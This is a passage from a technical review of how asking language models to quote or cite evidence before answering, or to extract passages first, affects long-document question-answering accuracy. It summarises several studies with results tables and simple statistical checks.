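Wu and colleagues also compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On tests of general knowledge, multi-hop questions and school mathematics, switching off retrieval heads hardly affected the direct answers but badly hurt the reasoning. They suggest that the direct answers came mostly from memory, while the reasoning depended on repeatedly retrieving information from the input. Asking for quotes might likewise make a model rely more on the document and less on memory, but they didn't test this.

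The definition covers only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the definition can miss heads that find text by meaning. Answering the question about brandade requires finding text by meaning, because the question shares no important word with the line about being vegan.

Ye and colleagues used retrieval heads selected by how much weight they put on text relevant to the question. They gave Qwen3-8B a long list of links between points and asked it to follow a path from one point to another. As the list grew, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, though, the right link was still among the 5% that the retrieval heads weighted most heavily. Its weight had shrunk because the heads were spreading their weight over many more links. So part of the model could still pick out the right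 text even when the model no longer answered correctly.

Ye and colleagues made every attention head put more weight on the text that the retrieval heads had picked out. This improved results on two hard long-document benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms. Writing a quote might have a similar effect, since it repeats only the relevant words. It could also reduce distraction from passages that look relevant but aren't, though those passages are still in the input when the model quotes and answers in a single reply. Extract-then-answer removes them and shortens the input, which may also help because Du and colleagues found that length by itself lowers accuracy.

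### More computation before the answer

A model performs another round of computation for every token it writes, so quoting passages first adds computation before it commits to an answer.

Quoting a passage also lets the model process it again after reading the question. In most language models, the internal representation of a token can draw only on earlier tokens. If the document comes before the question, the representations of the document can't take the question into account. The model writes the quote after both, so it can use the question when processing the quoted text.

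In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested a related idea by sending the whole prompt twice. While processing the second copy, the model can use everything in the first. Across seven models answering without reasoning, repetition gave significantly better results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worse results in none. On a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, it raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length didn't help, so the gain came from repeating the text, not from the added length.

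This doesn't prove that quotes will work as well. The dots were in the prompt, so the test is weak evidence about tokens the model writes itself. Liu and colleagues also put the question both before and after the documents. That made models nearly perfect at looking up random identifiers but changed little for questions about Wikipedia passages, which are much closer to ordinary use.

If the number of tokens matters, a list of line numbers offers little extra room for computation. When Banerjee and colleagues also asked for up to three sentences of reasoning in their evidence prompt, accuracy on two-step questions rose for every model, by an average of 12.3 points. But they also told the models that they might have to infer the answer, whereas the original instruction was to answer "entirely from the context". The brandade question requires an inference, so the looser instruction may explain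 part of the gain.

### Wrong passages, strict formats and refusals

A bad quote can also lower accuracy, because it can influence everything the model writes after it. Suppose a model starts its reply about the Heron by quoting line 1, which is out of date and puts the boat in the north shed. The model is then likely to quote line 2 next, because it is about booking boats in the north shed. Its reply would already be based on the wrong shed before it used line 5.

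Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, give an example of early commitment in mathematics. Asked how much water was in a mixture of drinks, Llama 3.1 8B began with "16 liters", worked out the correct 15 a few sentences later, and then went back to 16. The researchers chose the problem to show a contrast between models, so we can't infer from it how often this happens. The example is also an argument against answering first, because the early mistake was the answer itself, whereas a wrong quote leaves the answer open.

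Wu and colleagues observed models selecting the wrong passage even with all their heads switched on. The retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. The resulting quote can be accurate but irrelevant, and checking that its words occur in the document won't reveal the problem.

Format demands could also lower accuracy. Pushkin and colleagues found that Mathstral, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 83.8% of school problems when the prompt contained only the problem, but at most 74.2% when the prompt also included worked examples from the dataset. They think the examples forced the model to imitate an unfamiliar style. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning and required answers in JSON, as many evidence prompts do. On one level of the test, 11 of 13 models produced valid JSON less often when they wrote out their reasoning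 first, and Mistral-7B fell from 70.4% valid replies to 7.3%. An automatic scorer can't give credit for an answer it can't read, so an evidence step may lower measured accuracy even if the model has found the right answer.

Banerjee and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On two-step questions, three sentences of reasoning and a plain answer beat the evidence prompt by 27.2 points on average. Reasoning combined with line citations and JSON beat the evidence prompt by 12.3 points. The advantage was thus about 15 points smaller when the prompt added citations, JSON, a grounding restriction and permission to reply "NA". The comparison can't separate the effects of those four changes.

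Finding evidence first can also lower accuracy when the prompt lets the model abstain, because a model that has selected the wrong passages may conclude that the document has no answer. In Banerjee and colleagues' test on research papers, five models refused 13 to 18% of the answerable questions even with the full papers in view. In a later experiment, they added the paper's title to each paragraph in the search index, because the search program had trouble telling which paper a paragraph came from. The search then found all the evidence for 61.0% of questions, up from 43.5%, and refusals of answerable questions fell by 5 to 8 points. The prompt and the models were the same, so better selection probably caused the fall.

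These refusals lower *a*₀ in the break-even formula. But the formula assumes that every question has an answer. If some do not, refusing after an unsuccessful search is sometimes correct, so an evidence step could help.

### Do models that already reason gain less?

A model that reasons before it replies may already have found and compared the passages, so asking it to show them would repeat that work. In the formula, reasoning raises the baseline *b*, which leaves less room for writing out the passages to improve accuracy. This is a hypothesis, supported mostly by evidence from similar techniques.

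Prompt repetition won 47 of 70 tests without reasoning, but when Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, it won only 5 of 28, with one loss and 22 ties. They expected this, because reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt. Asking a reasoning model to quote the document could be redundant in the same way.

Pushkin and colleagues found a similar pattern for the phrase "Let's think step by step" on school mathematics:

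| Model | Problem only | With the phrase | Share of errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathstral 7B, specialised in mathematics | 83.8% | 86.1% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general but strong at reasoning | 88.6% | 90.9% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 67.3% | 81.4% | 43% |

The phrase removed a smaller share of the first two models' errors, so their having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the difference. But these are small models, tested on short problems that didn't require searching a document.

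Other results suggest that reasoning doesn't always replace an evidence step. *ContractEval* (2025) asked models to find contract clauses relevant to a legal risk. Turning on thinking mode lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for most of the Qwen3 models. One suggested reason is that the models included irrelevant clauses. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that some kinds of context shorten a model's reasoning. Asking for maximum effort made the reasoning 10 to 15% longer, but the difference between contexts remained. A model could therefore reason carefully about a short question but too briefly about the same question in one of these contexts, where asking for evidence might still help.

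A result from OpenAI's o3-mini is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The model reasons internally before every reply, yet it gained 12 points on two-step questions when Banerjee and colleagues added visible reasoning to the evidence prompt. As before, the gain may have come from the new prompt allowing inference. Their comparison of prompts with and without citations comes closest to a direct test, but the gains don't differ consistently between models that reason and models that don't, and Banerjee and colleagues don't report the reasoning settings.

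A direct test would run one model with reasoning on and off, each with and without a request for evidence. If the hypothesis is right, the request should improve accuracy more when reasoning is off. There seems to be no published experiment with this design. Researchers couldn't run it on the newest Claude models, because their reasoning can't be turned off.

Even where a model has a switch for turning off reasoning, it may not work completely. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models and found that the switch suppressed visible reasoning fairly well on yes-or-no questions but less well on open-ended ones. Telling a model to think step by step could bring the reasoning back even with reasoning switched off. A request for evidence might do the same, and the "off" condition would then measure the combined effect of quoting and reasoning.

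## Same document and question, with and without a request for evidence

The most direct way to measure the effect of asking for evidence first is to ask a model the same question about the same document with and without that request. The model has the full document both times. Few experiments do this, and most of them also change something else between the two prompts.

### Anthropic's test on government documents

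Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in September 2023 on Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 2, both now long outdated. The source was a public government record from July of that year, newer than Claude's training data, so the models were unlikely to know its contents. Claude wrote five multiple-choice questions about each section, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. For each question, the testers joined random sections into a document of roughly 70,000 to 95,000 tokens.

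The test excluded the roughly 10% of questions that Claude Instant got wrong even when it saw only the relevant passage. When it saw an unrelated section instead, it chose the right answer 34% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. So the remaining questions mostly tested whether a model could find a passage it was able to understand.

In half of the prompts, Claude had to copy relevant quotes into a scratchpad, a marked-off part of its reply, before answering. The testers tried prompts with and without the scratchpad in four versions: with no worked examples, with two general-knowledge examples, and with two or five examples about other parts of the same document. The scratchpad helped in every direct comparison. Examples from the same document also helped, but the general-knowledge ones didn't.

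Claude 2 faced only the plain prompt and the prompt that had worked best for Claude Instant, which combined quotes with examples. Its accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.961. That looks small, but the error rate fell from 6.1% to 3.9%:

(0.061 − 0.039) ÷ 0.061 ≈ 0.36

This is 36% fewer errors, or 22 more right answers per thousand questions. The Claude 2 test combined the quotes and the examples, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed.

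The combination could also lower accuracy when the relevant passage was at the end of the document. Anthropic suggested that the examples had increased the distance between that passage and the answer. Writing out quotes also adds distance, but a correct quote repeats the passage just before the answer. Anthropic considered the loss minor because only a small part of a document is at its very end.

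### One opening sentence for Claude 2.1

Anthropic's next result showed a much larger effect. AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* recounts that after the release of Claude 2.1, someone pasted a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park into a 470-page document of essays about startups. The model did very badly at answering questions about the sentence.

Anthropic repeated the test with one change. It started Claude's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and let the model continue. This raised the score from 27% to 98%, according to Willison (2023) in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*.

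Much of that gain may come from overcoming the model's reluctance to answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* reports that Anthropic had trained Claude 2.1 to make fewer inaccurate statements, so the model tended not to answer when a document offered too little support. In another example, the testers added a line to a legal text declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day", and Claude 2.1 refused to recognise the holiday. A model can find such a line and still not use it in its answer. The added opening presupposes that a relevant sentence exists, so a refusal no longer fits as a continuation. If Claude 2.1 had been unable to find the sentence, the same opening would probably have led it to quote a wrong one.

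This explanation may not cover the whole effect, because The Decoder also reports an improvement for sentences that did fit their document. Anthropic had acknowledged that its first long-context models sometimes missed information in the middle of a text, and starting a quote may have helped with that too. An opening that discourages refusal without asking for a quote, such as "The answer is:", would have been a useful control.

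The software company Arize re-ran the test and found a smaller benefit. Its *improving llm performance with effective prompting* reports that Anthropic's prompting guidance reduced total misses by 55%, from 165 to 74, while Anthropic's own figures imply a reduction of 97%. Both results come from a test with a deliberately misplaced sentence. Such a test is a poor guide to ordinary documents, where the passage that answers a question usually fits the text around it.

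### Naming the passage, with and without examples

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Few-shot Work in Long-Context?*, separated the effect of the evidence step from that of worked examples. They gave eight models from Google, Meta and Mistral texts of roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, divided into numbered passages, and compared three prompts:

- The first asks for the answer only.
- The second is zero-shot and asks for the numbers of the relevant passages before the answer.
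- The third, called DoubleDipper, adds three examples. A small model picks three passages at random from the same text and writes a question and answer about each. Each example shows the question, the passage number and the answer, in that order.

Averaged over all models and datasets, asking for passage numbers raised the score by 9.7 points, and DoubleDipper raised it by 16. The average hides large differences between datasets. This table shows the mean score of the eight models on each one:

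| Dataset | Scored by | Answer only | Passage numbers first | DoubleDipper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | Word overlap | 20.0 | 44.2 | 53.2 |
| 2Wiki (multi-hop) | Word overlap | 13.2 | 30.1 | 36.3 |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | Word overlap | 9.0 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| MonoRel (comparing two people) | Accuracy | 71.5 | 78.1 | 86.4 |
| PIR (people in rooms) | Accuracy | 72.1 | 78.0 | 91.4 |
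| SRT (applying a rule to facts) | Accuracy | 54.3 | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| Lost-in-the-middle | Accuracy | 61.7 | 62.9 | 61.5 |

The zero-shot request raised scores by 18 points on average on the three datasets scored by word overlap, but by only about 3 points on the four scored by accuracy. On Lost-in-the-middle, which uses Liu and colleagues' questions about Wikipedia passages, the gain was about one point, and three of the eight models did worse.

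The scoring may explain much of this difference. Word overlap is an F1 score, which penalises every word in the reply that is not in the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Johan Remkes" and a model gives a correct ten-word sentence containing that name. Recall is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, precision is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, and the score is

2 × 0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 + 1) ≈ 0.33

An answer containing only the name would score 1. The instructions for these datasets did not specify short answers, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 10 on HotpotQA with the answer-only prompt, which seems to be due more to long answers than to wrong ones. A prompt with separate fields for evidence and answer probably shortens the answer, and that alone would raise the score.

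In another experiment, Cattan and colleagues gave the five open models the same kind of self-generated examples but left out the passage numbers, and the average score fell from 54.8 to 46.6. Answer length is less likely to explain this 8-point gap, because both versions showed the models what an answer should look like. These models averaged about 40 with the answer-only prompt, so the examples alone added about 7 points and naming the passages added another 8. This is fairly good evidence that naming the evidence first helped small models from 2024, at least when examples showed them how to do it.

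### Line numbers in texts of up to a million characters

Banerjee and colleagues published the largest and most recent comparison in October 2026. The answer-only prompt and the evidence prompt contain the same text with numbered lines, so the numbering can't cause a difference.

The first task was artificial. The text is a long list of unrelated one-line facts, and two of them together answer the question. For example, to name the wearable that came from a company based in Mumbai, a model has to combine a line about Himalaya Inc. launching a wearable called FitBand with another that gives the company's location as Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash got at least 98% right at every length from 10,000 to a million characters, with or without the request for line numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters. The request made no measurable difference, but the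 models had little room to improve.

The second, harder task is based on NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a sentence in book text and asks a question that shares few or no important words with it. The brandade question is a two-step version. The one-step version asks who can't eat fish-based meals, so the model doesn't need to know what brandade contains. At each length, a model answered 16 questions of each type, made from four versions of the hidden sentence, each placed in four positions. Each question is worth 6.25 points.

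Banerjee and colleagues describe gains of 9 to 19 points for the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models at 300,000 to 900,000 characters, but their detailed results are less uniform. Averaged over the one-step and two-step questions, 13 of the 24 combinations of model and length for these four models in that range show a gain of that size, seven show a smaller gain, one shows no change and three show a loss. All three losses were for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dropped 19 points at 900,000 characters. The open model GLM-5.2 had its largest gain, 16 points, at 700,000 characters, but lost 9 points at 900,000.

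Averaging over all the lengths that a model could handle gives a steadier picture. The last column counts the lengths at which two-step accuracy rose or fell:

| Model | Longest text, in characters | One-step change | Two-step change | Two-step: rose / fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 700,000 | +3.1 | +15.1 | 11 / 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,000,000 | 0 | +14.2 | 13 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 700,000 | +5.2 | +7.8 | 8 / 1 |
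| o3-mini | 700,000 | −8.3 | +3.1 | 6 / 2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 900,000 | +0.9 | +0.4 | 5 / 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | −1.7 | −1.3 | 4 / 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | −3.8 | −4.6 | 1 / 8 |
| GPT-5 | 1,000,000 | 0 | −5.4 | 1 / 11 |
| GPT-4o | 500,000 | −20.0 | −22.5 | 0 / 8 |

The tests at different lengths reuse the same few hidden sentences, so a model's results are not independent. Still, the direction of the effect is consistent for several models. When they had to cite lines, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash never did worse on two-step questions, and GPT-4o never did better. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost accuracy on these questions at every length up to 100,000 characters, with drops of 13 to 44 points.

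Text length does not fully explain the results either. On two-step questions about texts of only 10,000 characters, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 19 points, while GPT-4o lost 19.

### What else differed between the NoLiMa prompts

It would be wrong to attribute these changes to citation alone, because these are the two prompts that differ in five ways at once.

The grounding restriction could explain some of the losses, since a model that follows it strictly may reply "NA" to a two-step question, and the accuracy figures count "NA" as an error, just like a wrong name. The gains of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash are harder to explain, since the restriction and the permission to abstain should make two-step questions harder to answer. But the separate system message or the answer format might have helped these models, so the gains also don't isolate the effect of citing.

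The two reasoning prompts that Banerjee and colleagues tested give some idea of how much the rest of the bundle matters. One ended in a plain answer, and the other kept the demands of the evidence prompt. Their average advantages over the ordinary evidence prompt hide large differences between models. The table shows the gain in points on two-step questions for four of them:

| Model | Reasoning, then a plain answer | Reasoning, then lines and answer | Difference |
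| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +68.8 | +23.6 | 45.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | +42.3 | +23.6 | 18.7 |
| o3-mini | +33.3 | +12.0 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +31.3 | +25.5 | 5.8 |

The last column shows how much accuracy each model lost when it had to reason and also follow the evidence prompt. GPT-OSS-120B lost far more than the other three, which lost 6 to 21 points.

Every model did better on two-step questions with the prompt for reasoning and a plain answer than with the evidence prompt. The smallest advantage was GPT-5's, at 5.9 points, about as much as it lost in going from the answer-only prompt to the evidence prompt. GPT-4o's advantage was 30.8 points, more than the 22.5 it lost from the same change. The reasoning prompt would have been the better choice for someone who only wants the right answer to this kind of question, whether its advantage came from the reasoning or from its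 looser wording about inference.

Reasoning helped less on one-step questions. With a plain answer, it scored an average of 8.5 points higher than the evidence prompt. With line numbers and JSON, the average gain was 2.2 points, and three models did worse.

### Fifty questions about news articles

In the cleaner comparison, on news articles, the prompts differ only in the request for line numbers. The questions come from MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark whose questions need two to four facts from different articles. Each text contained all the articles with the needed facts and 20 others, about 241,000 characters in total. Banerjee and colleagues put 50 questions to three commercial models and 200 questions to three open ones:

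| Model | Questions | Answer only | With line numbers | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 68.0% | 82.0% | +14.0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 82.0% | 86.0% | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88.0% | 88.5% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 80.0% | 78.0% | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 75.0% | 54.0% | −21.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 200 | 75.5% | 48.2% | −27.3 |

Each of the 50 questions is worth two percentage points. GPT-5 answered two more questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash one fewer, so neither change means much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 34 correct answers to 41.

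How convincing that is depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which the published totals don't show. A sign test ignores the questions on which both prompts did equally well. It then assumes that each of the others was equally likely to change for the better or for the worse, and calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If seven answers improved and none got worse, the probability is

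*p* = 2 × (½)⁷ ≈ 0.016

If ten improved and three got worse, the net gain is the same, but

*p* = 2 × (286 + 78 + 13 + 1) ÷ 8,192 ≈ 0.09

The four numbers in the brackets count the ways in which 10, 11, 12 or all 13 of the changed answers could be improvements, and 8,192 is 2¹³, the number of all possible outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only 16 wrong answers to correct, so the weakest possible case is 16 improvements and nine losses, which gives a *p* of about 0.23. The best case is also slightly weaker evidence than its *p* of 0.016 suggests, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gain of three models. A standard correction for making three comparisons multiplies 0.016 by three, which gives about 0.05.

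The losses of the open models are much more certain. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 150 right answers to 108. Even in the weakest case, with 92 answers getting worse and 50 improving, *p* is below 0.001. Nemotron's loss is even larger. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the weaker open models have trouble answering and citing at the same time. The GPT-OSS-120B result agrees with the model's result on NoLiMa, and here the cause can't be a different grounding restriction or the use of JSON in only one of the prompts.

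### The same questions with retrieved passages

Further runs on the same 50 questions can be used to check Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain. Banerjee and colleagues replaced the articles with the top-ranked passages from a search of the whole collection, and again asked the questions with and without a request for line numbers. The cells show answer-only accuracy, accuracy with line numbers, and the change in points.

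| Passages retrieved | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 58 → 58 (0) | 24 → 42 (+18) | 38 → 38 (0) |
| 10 | 60 → 60 (0) | 36 → 48 (+12) | 44 → 44 (0) |
| 25 | 70 → 64 (−6) | 38 → 62 (+24) | 50 → 46 (−4) |
| 50 | 72 → 72 (0) | 56 → 70 (+14) | 58 → 64 (+6) |
| 100 | 74 → 76 (+2) | 58 → 68 (+10) | 58 → 62 (+4) |
| 200 | 78 → 76 (−2) | 68 → 74 (+6) | 70 → 66 (−4) |

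Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 6 to 24 points at every setting. Its gain averaged 14 points, the same as with the full articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed by at most 6 points, some up and some down. The questions are the same each time, so these are not six independent replications. But the texts differ, and a gain that appears with all of them is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore probably benefited on these questions, though 50 questions are too few to say how much it would gain on others.

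Two of the open models also lost accuracy with retrieved passages. At 200 passages, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell by 15.5 points and Nemotron's by 22.5, while GLM-5.2's rose by 1.5.

The request for evidence may have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not GPT-5 because Claude Sonnet 4.5 otherwise held back answers when it had only partial evidence, much as Claude 2.1 had done, and having to list lines led it to give one. One clue is its low score with the answer-only prompt when it was given only the top four passages, which contained all the needed facts for just 14% of the questions. It answered 24% correctly, against 58% for GPT-5. The accuracy figures can't confirm this explanation, because they don't distinguish refusals from mistakes. Another possibility is that GPT-5 had already located the evidence in its own reasoning.

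A model's result on one task also doesn't predict its result on another. Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points on NoLiMa's two-step questions and nothing on the news questions, while GPT-5 lost 5 points on NoLiMa's and gained 4 on the news questions. The kind of question could explain this, but so could the prompts, which differ from each other in more ways on NoLiMa than on the news questions.

### Did the line numbers come first?

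A gain from citing supports evidence-first prompting only if the model cites before it answers. The sample output in the NoLiMa prompt has the evidence before the answer, so a model that copies that format cites first.

For the news questions, it is unclear whether the models cited lines before or after answering. Banerjee and colleagues describe the record as having "answer and lines fields" but don't print the template in the paper, and JSON allows fields in any order. If the models answered first, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 14 points would have to come from the instruction itself, for example because asking for references changes how the model processes the text.

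### Better answers with incomplete citations

The simplest explanation for a gain would be that the model lists everything it needs and then answers from the list. The citations don't fit this well. When the NoLiMa text stated both of the facts needed for a two-step question, GPT-4o was not the only model that often left one out:

| Model | Cited the fact about the character | Cited the fact about the food or drink |
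| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11.8% | 6.5% |

On the news questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the most from the request for evidence, but it often left out the second fact. It cited every required line in only 10% of its replies, compared with 36% for GPT-5 and 40% for Gemini 3 Flash.

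When the search returned 200 passages instead of four, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 42% to 74%, while its share of complete citations fell from 30% to 14%. The extra passages gave the model more of the facts it needed, but also more lines to choose from when citing.

An incomplete list of references may still help the model if a single relevant line is enough to guide it toward the right answer, but it is much less useful to a reader who wants to check that answer. On the news questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 82% of the time, but only 8% of its replies had both a correct answer and a full set of references. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 54% and 2%.

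### When the text contradicts common knowledge

Citing lines doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. Banerjee and colleagues planted false statements in some of the NoLiMa texts, for example that falafel contains minced lamb or that black coffee is brewed in steamed milk. A vegan character therefore can't eat falafel according to the text, but can according to general knowledge.

All models had to cite lines in this test. When the second fact was true, as in the brandade example, they answered correctly 76.2% of the time on average. When it was false, they followed the text 69.2% of the time. Accuracy fell by about 16 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by about 12 each for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 79% to 72% for GLM-5.2. Only Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. The models also cited both kinds of lines less often when the second fact was false, by 7.4 points for the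 fact about the character and 4.6 points for the false statement.

With contradictions, the share of replies with both a right answer and the right lines fell from 49.9% to 44.0%, and the gap between that share and the share with a right answer narrowed from 26.3 percentage points to 25.2. Banerjee and colleagues write that contradictions widen this gap, but their averages don't show that. The joint score did fall by more in relative terms, by 12% compared with 9% for right answers alone.

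This test had no answer-only version, so it can't show whether asking for lines made models more or less willing to follow a text they had reason to doubt. The same limitation applies to the newest commercial models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which answered questions about research papers with the evidence prompt only. No one seems to have published a comparison of the two kinds of prompt on the commercial models released since then.

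## Answering from the extracted passages alone

In the previous section's comparisons, the whole document was still in the model's input when it answered. Extract-then-answer replaces the document with the extracted passages before the model answers, which makes the input much shorter.

### What each call receives

Du and colleagues print both prompts for their version of the procedure. The first contains numbered documents, a question, and an instruction to copy the most relevant documents in full, word for word, each under its number, and to write nothing else. In their example, the question is what type of film *500 Years Later* and *Manson* both are. The model copied documents 2 and 20, which each describe one of the films.

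A program then builds the second prompt by replacing the full set of documents with the two copied ones and adding the same question. As in a new chat, only the copied text carries over. Given this prompt, the model answered "Documentary film".

This second prompt doesn't include the original documents, so the model can't go back for a passage it failed to extract. If it had left out document 2, the second prompt would have contained nothing about *Manson*. The model might still have answered "documentary", from memory or by guessing that the two films are alike, so a right answer doesn't prove that the extraction was complete. The model also can't correct a miscopied passage by checking it against the original.

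Newer models also leave out evidence when they select passages. Banerjee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on text from NoLiMa. When the text stated both facts needed for the answer, the model cited the one about the food or drink only 21% of the time. A second call given only the cited lines would usually have lacked a needed fact, though a prompt that asks for everything relevant might lead the model to cite more lines.

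### Accuracy falls even when a model can recite the evidence

The main argument for accepting this risk is that long inputs seem to make models worse at using the information they find. Du and colleagues took short problems, split each into evidence and a question, and put text from essays by the investor Paul Graham between the two. The tasks were adding up three of 50 listed variables, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and writing short programs (HumanEval). In a separate run, the models had to recite the evidence and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure.

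The table shows the change in percentages from no filler to about 30,000 tokens:

| Model and task | Accuracy | Exact recitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sums | 96.0 → 11.0 | 100 → 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 87.8 → 75.5 | 99.1 → 89.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 63.2 → 39.0 | 97.0 → 97.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programs | 57.3 → 9.7 | 100 → 89.2 |
| Mistral 7B, sums | 68.0 → 2.0 | 100 → 99.0 |
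| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 70.6 → 36.4 | 95.3 → 84.6 |
| Mistral 7B, multiple choice | 54.1 → 33.8 | 97.4 → 68.5 |
| Mistral 7B, programs | 34.8 → 0 | 81.5 → 91.0 |

Mistral recited 99% of the lists of variables but solved only 2% of the sums. The "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title is too strong for some of the other results, where recitation also got worse. A bigger problem is that the models recited and solved in separate runs. The recitation scores show that a model can find the evidence when told to, but the model may not have found that evidence while solving the problem.

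Three control experiments deal with this. In one, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. In another, they moved the spaces to the front, so that the evidence came right before the question. In the last, they masked the filler, which means that the model's attention could not reach it at all, although it still counted towards the distance between evidence and question. These are the losses in points at 30,000 tokens of filler:

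| Filler | Llama, sums | Llama, multiple choice | Mistral, sums | Mistral, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays in between | 85.0 | 24.2 | 66.0 | 20.3 |
| Spaces in between | 48.0 | 20.2 | 28.0 | 14.0 |
| Spaces in front | 20.0 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Masked filler in between | 50.0 | 21.1 | 34.0 | 11.8 |

So distraction by the essays explains a good part of the loss on sums but little of Llama's loss on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy still falls when the filler is masked and the model can't attend to it. Du and colleagues suspect that models learn a positional bias in training. Both controls are incomplete, though, because masking keeps the evidence far from the question, and spaces in front still give the model something to attend to. "Length alone" therefore probably covers at least two effects, and extraction would remove both.

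In one failure, the model was given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, with 25,000 spaces before the question. It wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it couldn't work out x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

Commercial models lost much less in most of the tests with spaces. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics, 1 on multiple choice and none on sums, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on mathematics. But an older Claude Sonnet model's multiple-choice score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was probably refusing or replying in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. These models are now outdated, and the length effect may be even smaller in current ones.

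### What the shorter prompt gains

Du and colleagues then tested extraction as a remedy. These are Mistral 7B's scores on the lengthened GSM8K problems, with essays as filler:

| Length in tokens | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Extract-then-answer | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

With the longest inputs, the score nearly doubled. But this task makes extraction easy. The evidence is a single block at the start, nothing in the essays resembles a school mathematics problem, and the block includes worked reasoning steps as well as the problem. Extraction also added 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove, so some of the gain must come from something other than a shorter input, such as restating the problem.

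RULER, an established benchmark for long inputs, is harder because the model has to pick the right documents out of many similar ones. Questions in its QA1 task need one passage, and those in QA2 are multi-hop. Du and colleagues report results for GPT-4o:

| Input length in tokens | QA1, direct → extracted | QA2, direct → extracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 90.4 → 92.2 | 71.2 → 73.2 |
| 8,000 | 87.2 → 89.8 | 71.4 → 74.0 |
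| 16,000 | 88.8 → 89.8 | 69.4 → 72.8 |
| 32,000 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 68.4 → 72.4 |
| 64,000 | 87.8 → 88.4 | 67.0 → 70.6 |
| 128,000 | 88.2 → 88.2 | 63.2 → 65.4 |

Extraction never lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in these experiments, but the gains were small, and each experiment ran only once. The gains also didn't grow steadily with input length, though they should have if shortening the input were all that mattered. On QA1 the gain disappeared at 128,000 tokens, and on QA2 it peaked at 32,000. This is probably because the model selects all the passages it needs less often when the input is longer, which brings it closer to the break-even point.

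When extraction failed, the open models scored below their own baseline on RULER. Du and colleagues left these models out because fixing such failures was not the paper's aim. Without their scores, the published gains make the method look more reliable than it is.

### Page numbers instead of copied text

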